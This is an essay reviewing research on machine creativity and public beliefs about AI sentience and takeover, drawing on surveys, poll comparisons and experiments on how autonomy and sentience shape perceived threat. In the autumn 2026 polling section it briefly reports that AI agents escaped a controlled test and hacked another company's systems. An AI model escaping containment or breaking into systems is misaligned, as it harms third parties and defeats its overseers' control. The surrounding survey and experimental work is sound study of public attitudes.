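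People can fairly change the test for creativity if the old one turns out not to measure what they wanted it to measure. It is a bad sign if nobody had thought of the new requirement until a machine met the old one, or if most people would fail it too. The objection that a machine "only recombines what it has read" would also exclude many novelists. The objection that "it is only calculation" is equally weak, because it describes how a machine works, not what it has produced.

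De Toffoli and Duede's argument meets these standards better than most. They deny that AI has solved the Navier–Stokes problem because it gave an answer without the understanding that mathematicians want from a proof. They cite a 1994 essay by the mathematician William Thurston, and the institute that offers the prize explains that a proof gives "not only certitude, but also understanding", so they did not invent this requirement to keep machines out. They also hold people to a similar standard, describing how Thurston's own brilliant but incomplete proofs had become an obstacle to others.

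Even so, a problem seems solved once everyone knows the answer and a computer has checked the proof. It would be clearer to say that mathematicians don't yet understand the solution. Machines may also come to produce solutions that people can understand. De Toffoli and Duede published in September, and by December an AI model had produced a five-page argument that people could read. They had partly prepared for this by adding that mathematics also includes developing concepts, asking new questions and connecting distant subjects. Tao, in a lecture that McBurnett quotes, wants mathematicians to give less credit for being first to a proof and more for explaining it. This makes sense whether or not machines count as creative, because explanations are now scarcer than proofs.

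If creating means producing something new and valuable, then machines can create. They combine ideas and explore possibilities, in a few cases better than anyone before them. It is less clear that they can transform a subject. AlphaGo's Move 37 is perhaps the best evidence that they can, though people had to work out its implications. No machine has yet founded a new branch of mathematics or a school of painting that others then joined. This is only weak evidence that none ever will, since very few people have done so either and such achievements can take decades to recognise.

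Jefferson's version is the hardest to refute, because no theorem or poem can show that the machine that produced it felt or meant anything. That version may matter most to a reader who wants to know another mind, but it doesn't reassure anyone who worries about being outwitted.

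## What do people believe about machine minds and machine takeover?

Nobody can yet show whether a machine feels anything, but most people have an opinion about it, and psychologists can measure those opinions.

### Agency and experience

The usual way of measuring mind perception goes back to a 2007 study by the psychologists Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner. They showed volunteers on a website pairs of characters from a set of 13, which included a baby, a dog, a dead woman, God and a robot called Kismet. The volunteers judged which character in each pair had more of a given capacity, such as feeling pain or making plans. The study covered 18 capacities and collected about 2,400 completed questionnaires.

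People who credited a character with hunger usually also credited it with fear, pain, pleasure and consciousness. Self-control, memory, planning and thought also went together. The researchers called the first dimension experience and the second agency. Experience accounted for 88 per cent of the variation in the ratings and agency for 8 per cent.

Kismet scored moderately on agency and close to zero on experience. God scored highest on agency and also low on experience, so people could evidently imagine with ease a mind that plans but feels little. Bostrom's paperclip machine would score roughly as God did, while the machine in the awakening story would have to score high on both.

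The Sentience Institute, an American organisation that studies attitudes to animals and AI, has since used the same two dimensions for newer machines. *2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat, 2026) describes a study that covered 14 kinds of AI and 12 other things. The 975 participants rated the AIs' agency between that of lifeless objects and ants. They rated ChatGPT about as capable as a rock of feeling pleasure and pain.

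### How many people think some AI is sentient?

The same institute runs the most detailed series of surveys on the subject. *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2023) focuses on how people see sentient AIs and what they think we would owe them. The institute surveyed 1,232 American adults in 2021, 1,169 in 2023, and another 1,099 between May and July 2023 for a supplement on AI safety, for a total of 3,500. The participants came from commercial panels and matched the census on age, sex, region, ethnicity, education and income.

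In *Public Opinion on AI Safety*, Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis (2023) defined sentience for participants as being able to have "positive and negative experiences", such as happiness or suffering, and then asked whether any robots or AIs that existed in 2023 were sentient. People could answer yes, no or not sure. About one in five said yes, roughly the same as in 2021, although ChatGPT had come out in between.

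The researchers also defined robots and AIs as "intelligent entities built by humans", a category that included virtual copies of human brains. Calling something an intelligent entity may encourage people to see a mind in it, but those with doubts could answer "not sure".

Many more people wanted to prevent sentient machines than believed in them. In 2023, 69 per cent supported a global ban on developing sentience in robots and AIs, and 63 per cent supported banning artificial general intelligence that is smarter than humans. Seventy-one per cent agreed that sentient AIs deserve to be treated with respect, and 38 per cent supported legal rights for them. These percentages exclude people with no opinion, so the shares of all adults are somewhat lower.

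The 69 per cent figure apparently comes from the supplement, because the main survey that year found 62 per cent support for the same ban. The question appeared among others about how to treat sentient machines in the main survey, but among questions about danger in the supplement. The two samples also differed, but the change of context could easily account for the seven-point gap.

*Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) gives later results. In November and December 2024, 1,099 adults from the usual panels answered the questions. Seventeen per cent thought sentient AI already existed, 45 per cent said it didn't and 38 per cent were unsure. The drop from about 20 to 17 per cent is small enough to be chance. Thirty-five per cent thought sentient AI was possible, 25 per cent thought it wasn't and 40 per cent were unsure. Support for the ban was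 58 per cent in 2021, 62 per cent in the main 2023 survey and 66 per cent in 2024. The institute ran the survey again in 2025, but its summary of that year gives no results.

The 2024 survey also included 1,510 Americans from Prolific, a website where many psychologists find participants. They were more educated and liberal than the main sample, and more of them had talked with a robot or AI (64 per cent, compared with 29 per cent). Only 11 per cent thought any AI was sentient, and 57 per cent supported the ban. The two samples differed significantly on 82 per cent of the questions, and adjusting for age, income, politics and experience with AI didn't reliably explain the gap. So studies that recruit only from such websites may underestimate how many Americans see minds in machines.

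### Two-thirds or one in five?

The psychologists Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming found a much higher figure in a survey of 300 American residents, published in 2024. They asked how capable ChatGPT was of having subjective experience, on a scale from "clearly not an experiencer" to "clearly an experiencer". Two-thirds chose a point above the lowest, attributing at least some possibility of consciousness to it.

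News stories wrongly reported that the study found most people think ChatGPT is conscious. The two-thirds figure includes anyone who chose 5 on a scale that runs to 100, though such a person would probably answer no or "not sure" if asked outright. The average rating was only about a quarter of the way up the scale. Pauketat and colleagues also asked about happiness and suffering, while Colombatto and Fleming asked about experience in general. The two results are compatible. Most Americans don't rule out consciousness in machines, but fewer than a quarter say they believe in it.

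People who used ChatGPT more often gave it higher ratings. This correlation could reflect causation in either direction, because someone who senses a mind in a chatbot may enjoy talking to it more. The finding also conflicts with the 2024 comparison, in which the sample with more experience of AI was less inclined to believe in sentient machines. Familiarity may affect people differently, or people who join Prolific may be more sceptical.

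*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) reports a survey of 582 AI researchers who had published at leading venues and 838 members of the American public. Respondents estimated the chance that AI systems with subjective experience would exist by various dates. The median researcher put it at 1 per cent by 2024, 25 per cent by 2034 and 70 per cent by 2100, while the median member of the public put it at 5, 30 and 60 per cent. The median researcher gave a 10 per cent chance that such systems would never exist, compared with 25 per cent for the median member of the public.

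AI researchers are therefore more doubtful than the public about consciousness in today's machines, but less doubtful about it in future ones. The belief that no machine could ever be conscious is more common among the public than among the people who build AI.

### What people fear before anyone suggests an answer

In 2019, Stephen Cave, Kate Coughlan and Kanta Dihal published the best-known study of public hopes and fears about AI in Britain, a survey of a nationally representative sample of 1,078 people. When asked what AI was, 42 per cent gave a plausible definition and 25 per cent said it meant robots. They were then shown descriptions of eight common stories about AI, four hopeful and four frightening, including one in which AI rises up against us. People felt more excitement than concern about only two of the eight, an easier life and a longer one. The other two hopeful stories, including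 one in which AI provides perfect companionship, worried more people than they excited.

But because the researchers supplied the stories, the results can't show how many people would have thought of an uprising without prompting. The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, came closer to measuring this in a November 2021 survey of 10,260 adults in the United States. Thirty-seven per cent were more concerned than excited about the increased use of AI in daily life. Pew asked these people to give their main reason in their own words. Nineteen per cent of them mentioned losing jobs, 16 per cent mentioned surveillance, hacking or privacy, and 8 per cent, or about 3 per cent of the whole sample, mentioned AI becoming too powerful or outsmarting people.

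The question asked only for a main reason, so others may also have feared being outsmarted but feared unemployment more. Still, most of the Americans who were worried did not give the fear at the centre of the singularity debate as their main reason.

Concern has grown since then. In June 2026, Pew found that 52 per cent of 3,488 American adults were more concerned than excited about AI and 9 per cent were more excited than concerned, according to SSRS, a polling company. In December, Park (2026) reported in *Americans’ Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026* that people had also become more worried about AI moving too fast, and that young adults were driving a rise in concern about education and the environment. Neither subject has much to do with superintelligence.

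People's picture of AI has probably become more ordinary too, since somebody who uses a chatbot every day has less need of a film to picture AI. In a February 2026 survey of 5,119 American adults, Pew asked an open question about which technology comes to mind when people think of AI. *What do Americans think AI is?* (Gottfried, Bishop and Anderson, 2026) reports that the answers included everyday things such as chatbots and smartwatches as well as science fiction. The main report, *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), found that 49 per cent used chatbots, compared with 33 per cent in 2024. Pew's questions were too different from the British ones to measure a trend in how people picture AI.

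People still use films to describe their fears about AI. In Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), Minnesota truck driver Ron Theusch says his main worry is losing his job to self-driving trucks, which he can imagine running all day and night. He then brings up *Terminator*, "where the robots came back and killed everybody", and adds that people relate to that. A pollster who asked Theusch for his biggest concern would have recorded jobs, but one who asked whether AI might threaten humanity could well have recorded a fear of killer robots.

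### The polls of autumn 2026

In September 2026 many Americans heard warnings about AI from people who worked on it. Evan Hubinger, a scientist at Anthropic, put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a decade at more than 10 per cent, and a colleague left the company over similar concerns. OpenAI had also disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a controlled test over the summer and hacked into another company's systems. Pollsters responded by asking people about survival and control.

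Sputnik's *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026) reports that 78 per cent of Americans saw at least some risk that AI would destroy humanity, in a poll by the firm Public First for the news site *Politico*. *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll, and Quinnipiac University Poll asked about human survival in *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Fortune reported a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago.

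| Poll of US adults | Date | What the pollsters asked | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public First, online | 13–15 September | How great is the risk of AI destroying humanity? | Almost certain 17%, large or moderate 46%, small 15%, none 7% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, online, 1,277 people | 17–20 September | Would slowing AI development be good or bad? | Good 55%, bad 13% |
| Quinnipiac | Published 30 September | How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival? | Very 38%, somewhat 35%, not so 14%, not at all 11% |
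| AP-NORC | Published 8 October | How important is it for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control? | Extremely or very important, about 80% |

In April 2023 the polling company YouGov found that 46 per cent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned about AI causing "the end of the human race on Earth". Concern has probably grown between that poll and Quinnipiac's, which found 73 per cent, but we can't tell from the two polls by how much, because people agree more readily that something could threaten survival than that it will end the human race.

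Some of the shifts in opinion that made headlines were small. Reuters reported that 39 per cent thought AI was having a negative impact on society, a new high, but this was up from 36 per cent a month earlier and the margin of error was three points. Only 11 per cent called the impact positive, so half the sample was unsure or gave no answer. Quinnipiac found that 53 per cent expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, a share that had barely changed since March.

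It is also unclear whether the 17 per cent who told Public First that destruction was almost certain meant it literally. If they expected to die soon, they would probably behave differently. Some may have been expressing strong disapproval of AI companies or repeating something alarming they had recently heard. Pollsters rarely ask people when they expect destruction or what they are doing about it, though such questions would help to tell these answers apart.

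The AIMS supplement included a question about when artificial superintelligence would arrive. The median answer was within a few years, but this excludes people who answered "never". Pauketat and colleagues deliberately left the term undefined to find out how people understood it, so some participants may have been thinking of a better version of ChatGPT.

### How the wording moves the answer

Polls taken in the same week of September 2026 gave quite different impressions of how much Americans would sacrifice for safety. Reuters and Ipsos asked which mattered more to the United States, developing AI safely and responsibly or keeping a lead over other countries, and 73 per cent chose safety while 23 per cent chose the lead. Public First asked whether people would accept falling behind other countries if safer systems required it. 43 per cent would, while 37 per cent preferred to take the risk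 and stay ahead. Safety was an easier choice in the Reuters and Ipsos poll because hardly anybody opposes responsibility and the question didn't ask people to accept falling behind.

People also seem to fear autonomous machines less than some other dangers. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, humans using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents doing so, 52 per cent chose humans and 33 per cent chose agents. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, from the same month, reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. The two results are compatible, since people can worry about both dangers and consider one worse. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think-tank, asked American voters to choose between economic disruption and AI falling out of human control, and they leaned towards economic disruption.

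Support for stopping AI depends heavily on what other options a poll offers. When Public First asked people to choose between pausing and continuing the development of more advanced systems, 48 per cent chose to pause and 31 per cent to continue. When Quinnipiac offered four options, 30 per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47 per cent wanted them to slow down. Many people who choose a pause from two options would probably prefer something milder.

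The Future of Life Institute (2025), which organised the open letter calling for a pause, surveyed 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025. Just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until someone proves it safe. According to the institute's summary, two-thirds also thought advanced AI was likely to cause "significant harm to humanity" if companies developed it without proper safeguards. Someone who expects companies to add those safeguards could agree without being very worried. The institute campaigns against superintelligence, which is a reason to read its questions carefully but not to dismiss the answers. Its figure for a pause is well above Public First's, perhaps because few people want to argue against proof of safety.

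Two polls found almost the same majority worried about the pace of AI. In February 2026, 63 per cent told Pew that AI was advancing too quickly, and in the autumn 64 per cent told AP-NORC that it was developing too fast. The other answers differed more. Pew offered "not sure" as an answer, and 16 per cent chose it, while AP-NORC's results include almost no undecided respondents. More of AP-NORC's respondents said that the pace was about right (27 per cent, against Pew's 19) or too slow (8 per cent, against 2). People who would otherwise have been undecided seem to have chosen one of these two answers, leaving the majority almost unchanged.

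Party politics may be starting to matter more. In YouGov (2026), a poll from the end of May, 71 per cent of Democrats and 66 per cent of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly. By October, AP-NORC found that about three-quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans said so. The pollsters differed, so part of the widening gap may come from their methods. But President Trump had opposed slowing AI down between the two polls, and YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found in September that 53 per cent of Democrats and 29 per cent of Republicans considered the risks very serious.

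### Differences between countries

In a Pew survey of 25 countries in the spring of 2025, Americans were among the most worried about AI, along with Italians and Australians. About half of Americans were more concerned than excited, compared with 16 per cent of South Koreans, the lowest share in any country surveyed.

Ipsos regularly asks people in about 30 countries whether they agree that products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says the overall share who agreed rose from 55 per cent in 2024 to 59 per cent in 2025, and that anxiety rose too. In 2024, 83 per cent agreed in China and 39 per cent in the United States. Ipsos interviews people online, and its Chinese participants are more urban and better educated than the country as a whole, which probably exaggerates the gap. But the gap is so large that it's unlikely to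 disappear in a better sample.

Japan doesn't fit a simple division into hopeful East and fearful West. In 2023, 23 per cent of Japanese participants told Ipsos that AI products made them nervous, the lowest share in any country surveyed, compared with 69 per cent in Australia. Geraci's theory that Shinto makes people more comfortable with robots would predict this. But it doesn't explain why South Koreans and Chinese people are also relaxed. People in all three countries may instead have seen AI do more for their economies, or heard fewer warnings from famous scientists.

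None of these international questions mentions takeover or consciousness. Someone in Shanghai could like AI products and still fear superintelligence, much as many Americans who use chatbots every day say AI is moving too fast. The surveys show that general unease about AI varies widely between countries, but not whether belief in the singularity does too.

### The public and the experts

AI experts are much more optimistic than the public about what AI will do for society. Pew surveyed 5,410 American adults in August 2024 and 1,013 AI experts, found through AI conference programmes, between August and October. Fifty-six per cent of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17 per cent of the public, and 47 per cent were more excited than concerned, compared with 11 per cent.

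People who have built a career on AI have reasons to like it, and they also know more about it than most people. Those who came to fear it may have left the field. The survey can't separate these explanations.

In late 2023, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The median researcher put the chance of AI causing human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, at 5 per cent. Some were asked instead about the chance of this happening because humans couldn't control advanced AI, and their median answer was 10 per cent. An outcome with one particular cause can't be more likely than the same outcome from any cause, so experts are also sensitive to wording. Mentioning a cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine.

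That 5 per cent is a probability, while the 73 per cent in Quinnipiac's poll is a share of people, so the two figures don't show that the public is far more frightened than the experts. A researcher who sees a 5 per cent chance of extinction could reasonably be very concerned, and would then count towards the 73 per cent. To compare the two groups, pollsters would have to ask both for a probability in the same words, as *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* did for consciousness.

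### How many people think machines only calculate?

None of these surveys measures the calculation-only frame as a whole, because none asks the same people both whether machines can feel and whether they can create. The closest match is the 1971 Canadian survey, in which 60 per cent chose "a very efficient mathematical machine" as the best description of a computer.

The 2024 AIMS results suggest that at most about 45 per cent of American adults firmly held the frame at that time. Anybody who holds it believes that AI has no consciousness and so can't be happy or suffer. They should therefore say that no existing AI is sentient, as 45 per cent of the main sample did. The real figure is lower if some of these respondents thought AI was creative, which seems likely two years after the release of ChatGPT and the first popular image generators. In the Prolific sample the limit would be 64 per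 cent.

In a stronger version of the frame, machines are not conscious and never could be. Only a quarter of the main sample thought sentient AI was impossible. People who weren't sure were the largest or second-largest group on both questions, and they accept neither the calculation-only frame nor the awakening story.

There is less evidence about whether people think machines are creative. Pew found in February 2026 that 21 per cent of adults thought chatbots helped their own creativity, 11 per cent thought chatbots hurt it, and most of the rest didn't use them. These answers are about the users' creativity, and a tool can help people be creative without being creative itself.

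### Does seeing a mind go with fear?

In the AIMS supplement, people who attributed more mental capacities to language models such as ChatGPT saw AI as less of a threat, were less cautious about developing it and trusted it more. Those who saw a greater risk of extinction tended to attribute less mind to the models. One would expect the opposite if the awakening story shaped what people fear.

Part of this correlation comes from how Pauketat and colleagues measured mind perception. They averaged ratings of 14 capacities, including being friendly with humans, upholding human values and maintaining goals that are safe for humans. Anyone who thinks a language model is friendly and safe will get a higher mind perception score and will naturally feel less threatened. Thinking that a model seeks power should raise both the score and the sense of threat, but that is only one of the 14 capacities.

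Their factor analysis is more informative, because it separates the capacities. Gray, Gray and Wegner had found two dimensions of mind, but the ratings of language models fell into three:

- thinking and getting on with people, which included being rational and being friendly
- self-direction, which included seeking power, having one's own motivations and choosing one's own goals
- feeling, which consisted of having feelings and experiencing emotions

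In such an analysis, a loading shows how strongly an item belongs to a dimension, and a value near 0 means that it hardly belongs at all. Seeking power had a loading of 0.86 on self-direction and 0.02 on feeling. So people didn't treat a model's power-seeking as part of its emotional life, although the films usually do. Self-awareness was the exception, with moderate loadings on both thinking and self-direction, which slightly resembles the awakening story. The researchers didn't report whether people who gave high ratings for self-direction were more afraid than those who gave high ratings for feeling, though that comparison would be the most informative.

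Unlike comparisons between individuals, comparisons between whole samples link higher mind perception with greater perceived threat. In 2024, the main sample scored higher than the Prolific sample on both mind perception (45.6 against 40.6, out of 100) and perceived threat (4.7 against 4.5, on a scale of agreement). Both also rose between 2021 and 2023. Two samples and two dates are too few to establish a pattern, and other differences between them could explain the results. But they are a reason not to conclude that people who see minds in machines are calmer in general.

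Science fiction shows a similarly mixed pattern. In the supplement, people who agreed that "reality matches science fiction" saw slightly more risk in AI, but they also trusted it more and felt more positive about it, and these links were stronger. People who called themselves science-fiction fans also tended to trust AI more. Fans may know friendly fictional machines, such as Data in Star Trek, as well as hostile ones like Skynet in The Terminator, or they may already have liked technology.

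Fear of AI has also grown without a clear rise in the belief that it is sentient. The share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37 per cent in 2021 to 52 per cent in 2026, while the share who thought some AI was already sentient stayed at around a fifth, at least until the end of 2024. Most people who told Quinnipiac that AI might threaten human survival probably don't believe the machines they use can feel anything.

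## Does the way AI is described change how much people fear it?

Surveys can show that people who see a mind in AI fear it more or less than others do, but not that one causes the other. In an experiment, researchers give randomly chosen groups different descriptions of a machine, then ask everyone the same questions. Such groups rarely differ much by chance, so if their answers clearly differ, the description is probably the reason.

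### Robots that can disobey

Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck (2017), in *Can we control it?*, showed Americans a video of robots performing various tasks. They presented the robots to one group as autonomous and able to disregard human commands, and to the other as able to do only what people told them. The study had 176 participants, all from the crowdsourcing website Mechanical Turk, according to *Security Considerations in AI-Robotics* (2023).

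People who watched the supposedly autonomous robots saw robots in general as a greater threat, both to jobs, resources and safety and to human identity and uniqueness. They also had more negative attitudes to robots and were more opposed to robotics research. Both kinds of threat helped to explain these attitudes, but the practical threats often explained more than the threats to identity and uniqueness.

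The robots in the first group were both independent and able to disobey, so we can't tell which of these properties alarmed people. The two don't always go together. A robot vacuum cleaner is fairly independent, since it finds its own way around the furniture, but nobody expects it to refuse to clean.

Yogeeswaran had also run an experiment on robots' looks with Livingstone, Bartneck and colleagues. Participants who heard that the robot they watched could outperform humans at physical and mental tasks found robots more threatening if it was an android, which closely resembles a person, than if it looked more mechanical. The robot's looks made no significant difference among participants who heard nothing about its abilities.

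Other psychologists have studied machines that seem to feel. *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?* explains that people expect machines to calculate and plan, but consider feeling a defining feature of humanity, so a machine that seems to feel violates their expectations. Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner found in 2012 that people who attribute feelings to machines also tend to find them eerie, and *Creepy cats and strange high houses* reports that other researchers have reproduced this. But according to Grundke (2024), people often also find a machine eerie if it has humanlike self-control, planning or thought. Eeriness is also different from fear of harm, since people can find waxworks eerie without thinking they are dangerous.

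According to *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026), a 2025 study by Michael Kitchens and Brian Meier found that an AI that could both think and feel was scarier than one that could do only one of these. Thinking is not the same as acting independently, though, and nobody had systematically compared the effects of autonomy and sentience until Pauketat and her colleagues set out to do so.

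### Corion and the cool breeze

Pauketat and colleagues began with three pilot studies of 374 American adults to find out what people understand by "autonomy" and "sentience". In the first, 124 people defined the words. They associated autonomy with independence, freedom, decision-making and control, and sentience with feeling, thinking, awareness and consciousness. In the second, 100 people ranked the capacities that belong to each. They put pain, pleasure and moods under sentience, but also free will, self-awareness and human-like intelligence. So the everyday idea of sentience includes some of the will that machines acquire in the awakening story. The third pilot tested the descriptions on 150 people.

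The four main experiments had 2,702 participants. The researchers preregistered them, which means that they published their predictions and methods in advance and so couldn't quietly change them to suit the results. Everyone read about Corion, an imaginary "smart artificial assistant" that does calculations, solves problems, and searches for and summarises information. Each version of Corion came with seven statements about its capacities and a short story about a cool breeze:

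- The autonomous Corion could turn itself on at any time and acted completely independently. When the breeze cooled the room, it switched itself on, dropped its calculations and decided to read about wind and heat instead.
- The non-autonomous Corion could never turn itself on. It stayed off until somebody needed a new calculation.
- The sentient Corion had a wide range of moods and emotions. It felt intense pleasure at the breeze and stayed content for a long time afterwards.
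- The non-sentient Corion had no moods, emotions or senses, and felt nothing when the temperature fell.

Experiment 1 varied only autonomy and experiment 2 only sentience. Experiments 3 and 4 varied both, so Corion had both, neither, or just one. All participants then read that Corion's boss had blamed it for a mistake and made it work overtime while its colleagues stopped. This story invites sympathy, which may have made participants slightly less likely to see Corion as a danger.

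Participants rated Corion's autonomy, sentience and mind on scales from 0 to 100. They then answered questions about AI in general on scales from 1 to 7. Three statements measured perceived threat, such as "Robots/AIs may be harmful to future generations of people". Others measured moral concern, such as whether robots and AIs deserve respect, and support for banning advanced kinds of AI.

The descriptions clearly changed how autonomous or sentient people thought Corion was. In experiment 1, people gave the autonomous Corion 75 out of 100 for autonomy and the non-autonomous one 12. In experiment 2, they gave the sentient Corion a 69 for sentience and the other version a 6.

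The effects on threat were far smaller. The table shows Cohen's d for perceived threat and for the longer of the two moral concern scales. Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. The values for experiments 3 and 4 were converted from the published F statistics with the formula d = 2√(F/df), which works for two groups of about equal size.

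| Experiment | People | Effect of autonomy on threat | Effect of sentience on threat | Effect of autonomy on moral concern | Effect of sentience on moral concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 254 | 0.28 | – | 0.44 | – |
| 2 | 256 | – | 0.32 | – | 0.24 (not significant) |
| 3 | 741 | 0.24 | not significant | 0.22 | 0.41 |
| 4 | 1,451 | 0.11 | not significant | 0.24 | 0.28 |

If d is 0.28 and you pick one person at random from each group, the one who read about the autonomous Corion will feel more threatened about 58 per cent of the time. If d is 0.11, this falls to 53 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected by chance. One reason the effects are small may be that the questions were about AI in general. People had no strong reason to change their minds about all AI because of one imaginary assistant.

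Autonomy raised perceived threat in all three experiments that varied it, while sentience did so only in experiment 2. Pauketat and colleagues suggest that people in experiment 2 assumed a sentient AI would also be autonomous. They had read nothing about autonomy, but they rated the sentient Corion about 37 points more autonomous than the non-sentient one. They may have feared this assumed autonomy. In experiments 3 and 4, the text specified both properties, and sentience no longer had a detectable effect on threat. An exploratory analysis of experiment 4 supports this explanation, but the researchers can't be sure, because ChatGPT also changed the news about AI before experiment 3.

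Even when the text specified how autonomous Corion was, people rated the sentient version as somewhat more autonomous. Describing Corion as more autonomous also made people see it as more sentient, but this effect was weaker. People apparently find it easier to imagine an autonomous machine without feelings than a sentient one that can't act on its own.

Sentience raised moral concern more than autonomy did in experiment 3, and slightly more in experiment 4. In the first two experiments, autonomy had the larger effect (0.44, versus 0.24 for sentience), but that comparison is less reliable because those experiments used separate groups of people.

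People who felt more threatened tended to support bans, with correlations between 0.45 and 0.58, but describing Corion as autonomous never increased that support. Describing it as sentient increased support in experiment 2, reduced it in experiment 3 and had no effect in experiment 4, so it probably has no dependable effect. Złotowski and his colleagues had found more opposition to robotics research after their video, perhaps because robots that ignore orders are more alarming than an assistant that starts reading.

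### What the pooled figures mean

Pauketat and colleagues then combined 42 effects from the four experiments, covering seven outcomes. The average effect was 0.90 for sentience and 0.70 for autonomy, a statistically significant difference. Taken alone, these figures might suggest that people fear sentient machines more than autonomous ones.

The averages are a poor measure of fear because they combine it with outcomes that have little to do with it. In experiment 2, sentience had an effect of 2.14 on how much mind people saw in Corion, nearly seven times its effect on threat. Leaving out the ratings of autonomy and sentience gave similar results, but the rating of mind was still included. The pooled analysis mainly confirms that people treat feeling as the core of having a mind.

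For perceived threat alone, the three autonomy effects average about 0.16 when weighted by sample size. The effect shrank as sample size grew, from 0.28 to 0.24 to 0.11. Small experiments often exaggerate effects, so 0.11 is probably the most reliable figure. Experiment 4 also dropped the explicit labels "autonomy" and "sentience", which may have weakened the effect.

The difference between the effects of autonomy and sentience is less certain than it looks. In experiment 4, autonomy's effect on threat was barely significant, with a p-value of 0.043 against the usual limit of 0.05, while sentience's effect was not significant, at 0.23. Two effects of similar size can easily fall on opposite sides of that limit. Experiment 3 shows a clearer gap. It seems fairly likely that autonomy frightens people more than sentience does, but the experiments don't establish by how much.

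### A machine that acts but feels nothing

Describing Corion as non-sentient didn't detectably make AI seem less threatening in experiments 3 and 4, which had nearly 2,200 participants between them. Telling people that a machine has no feelings therefore seems unlikely to reassure many of them, though explaining that it can't act without instructions may help a little. This fits the American survey in which people treated a language model's power-seeking as separate from its feelings.

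These experiments don't show that people fear an unfeeling machine as much as a feeling one. In pairwise comparisons of the four versions of Corion in experiment 3, the autonomous but unfeeling version scored higher on perceived threat than the version with neither property, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.067). The version with both properties scored significantly higher than the version with neither and the version that could only feel, though both differences were barely significant (p = 0.049). In experiment 4, none of these comparisons was significant.

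These results fit Kitchens and Meier's only loosely. Kitchens and Meier found that machines that could both think and feel were scarier than machines that could do only one, whereas adding feeling to an autonomous Corion made no clear difference. But the two studies varied different things, and Corion could solve problems in every version. The results agree better with those of Złotowski's team, since both studies found that autonomous machines make people warier of machines in general.

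The experiments also can't show how people would react to a machine far more capable than humans, because all four versions of Corion had the same modest skills. Nor did they vary creativity, the other half of the calculation-only frame. To test the whole frame, researchers would have to describe a very powerful machine as a mere calculator to one group and as creative or conscious to others.

Both experiments on autonomy tested how people respond to machines that can disobey. The autonomous Corion abandons the goal people gave it and chooses another, and Złotowski's robots could ignore commands. This is much closer to the awakening story than to Bostrom's paperclip machine, which sticks to its original goal whatever happens. We still don't know whether a machine that was too obedient would frighten people, or whether they would find it comforting until somebody explained the problem.

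Imaginary examples have other limits. People who read a page about Corion know that nothing depends on their answers, and they may guess what the researchers hope to find. A chatbot they had used for months could affect them quite differently. Some of the combinations are also strange. Pauketat and colleagues admit it is hard to picture a machine that feels but has no autonomy, and their best example is a computer made from living brain tissue.

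The participants came from Prolific, whose users are more sceptical about machine sentience than Americans in general. Because the researchers assigned descriptions at random, this doesn't spoil the comparison between groups. But people who take the idea of a feeling machine more seriously might react to it more strongly.

### Defending what makes us human

Machines can also threaten people's sense of being special. Ferrari and colleagues describe a Japanese study in which 900 people watched videos of humanlike robots and commented freely. Many feared that people would use the robots for evil, or that the robots would threaten human relationships and identity. *Stay back, clever thing!* (Liebold, Ohler and Stein, 2019), a study of 125 people, linked dislike of autonomous technology to both a lack of control and concern about human uniqueness. The study was correlational, so it can't show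 which causes which.

Psychologists often explain this with social identity theory, according to which people define themselves partly by the groups they belong to and want those groups to be distinct from others. If a town is proud of its bread and its river, and the next town opens better bakeries, the first town's residents can decide that the river is what really makes their town special, or that bread never mattered much.

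The Stanford psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin noticed that when people discussed AlphaGo's victories, the conversation drifted to what AI still couldn't do. In 2023 they published five studies with 5,111 participants. Simmons (2023), in *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI, What Does It Mean to Be Human?*, describes how they listed 20 human traits. Ten were traits that AI seemed to share, such as using logic and language, and ten seemed distinctive to humans, such as having a personality, being moral and feeling love. The psychologists checked this division by asking 200 people how capable humans and AI were of each trait.

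About 800 people then read either an article called "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" or one about the remarkable attributes of trees, and rated how essential each trait is to being human. Those who had read about AI rated the distinctive traits as more essential. Santoro and Monin called this the AI effect. In a later study, merely mentioning advances in AI produced it. They also tested whether participants were just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted, and concluded that this could not explain the whole effect.

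Santoro and Monin had expected people to also play down the traits humans share with machines, but people didn't. Santoro told Simmons that people still saw logic as part of human nature, even if machines had become better at it.

In *Our tools redefine what it means to be us*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) found that people tended to see agency, meaning abilities such as planning, communication and thought, as less essential to humans after reading that robots had it. Their three experiments had 920 participants in China. In the first, which had 240 participants, one group read that robots such as ChatGPT had reached a remarkable level of agency, another read that robots such as the Roomba vacuum cleaner still had very little, and a third read nothing. Participants then rated whether each ability was more essential for robots (1) or for humans (7). The average rating was 4.65 among those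 who read about capable robots, 5.20 among those who read about limited ones and 5.01 among those who read nothing.

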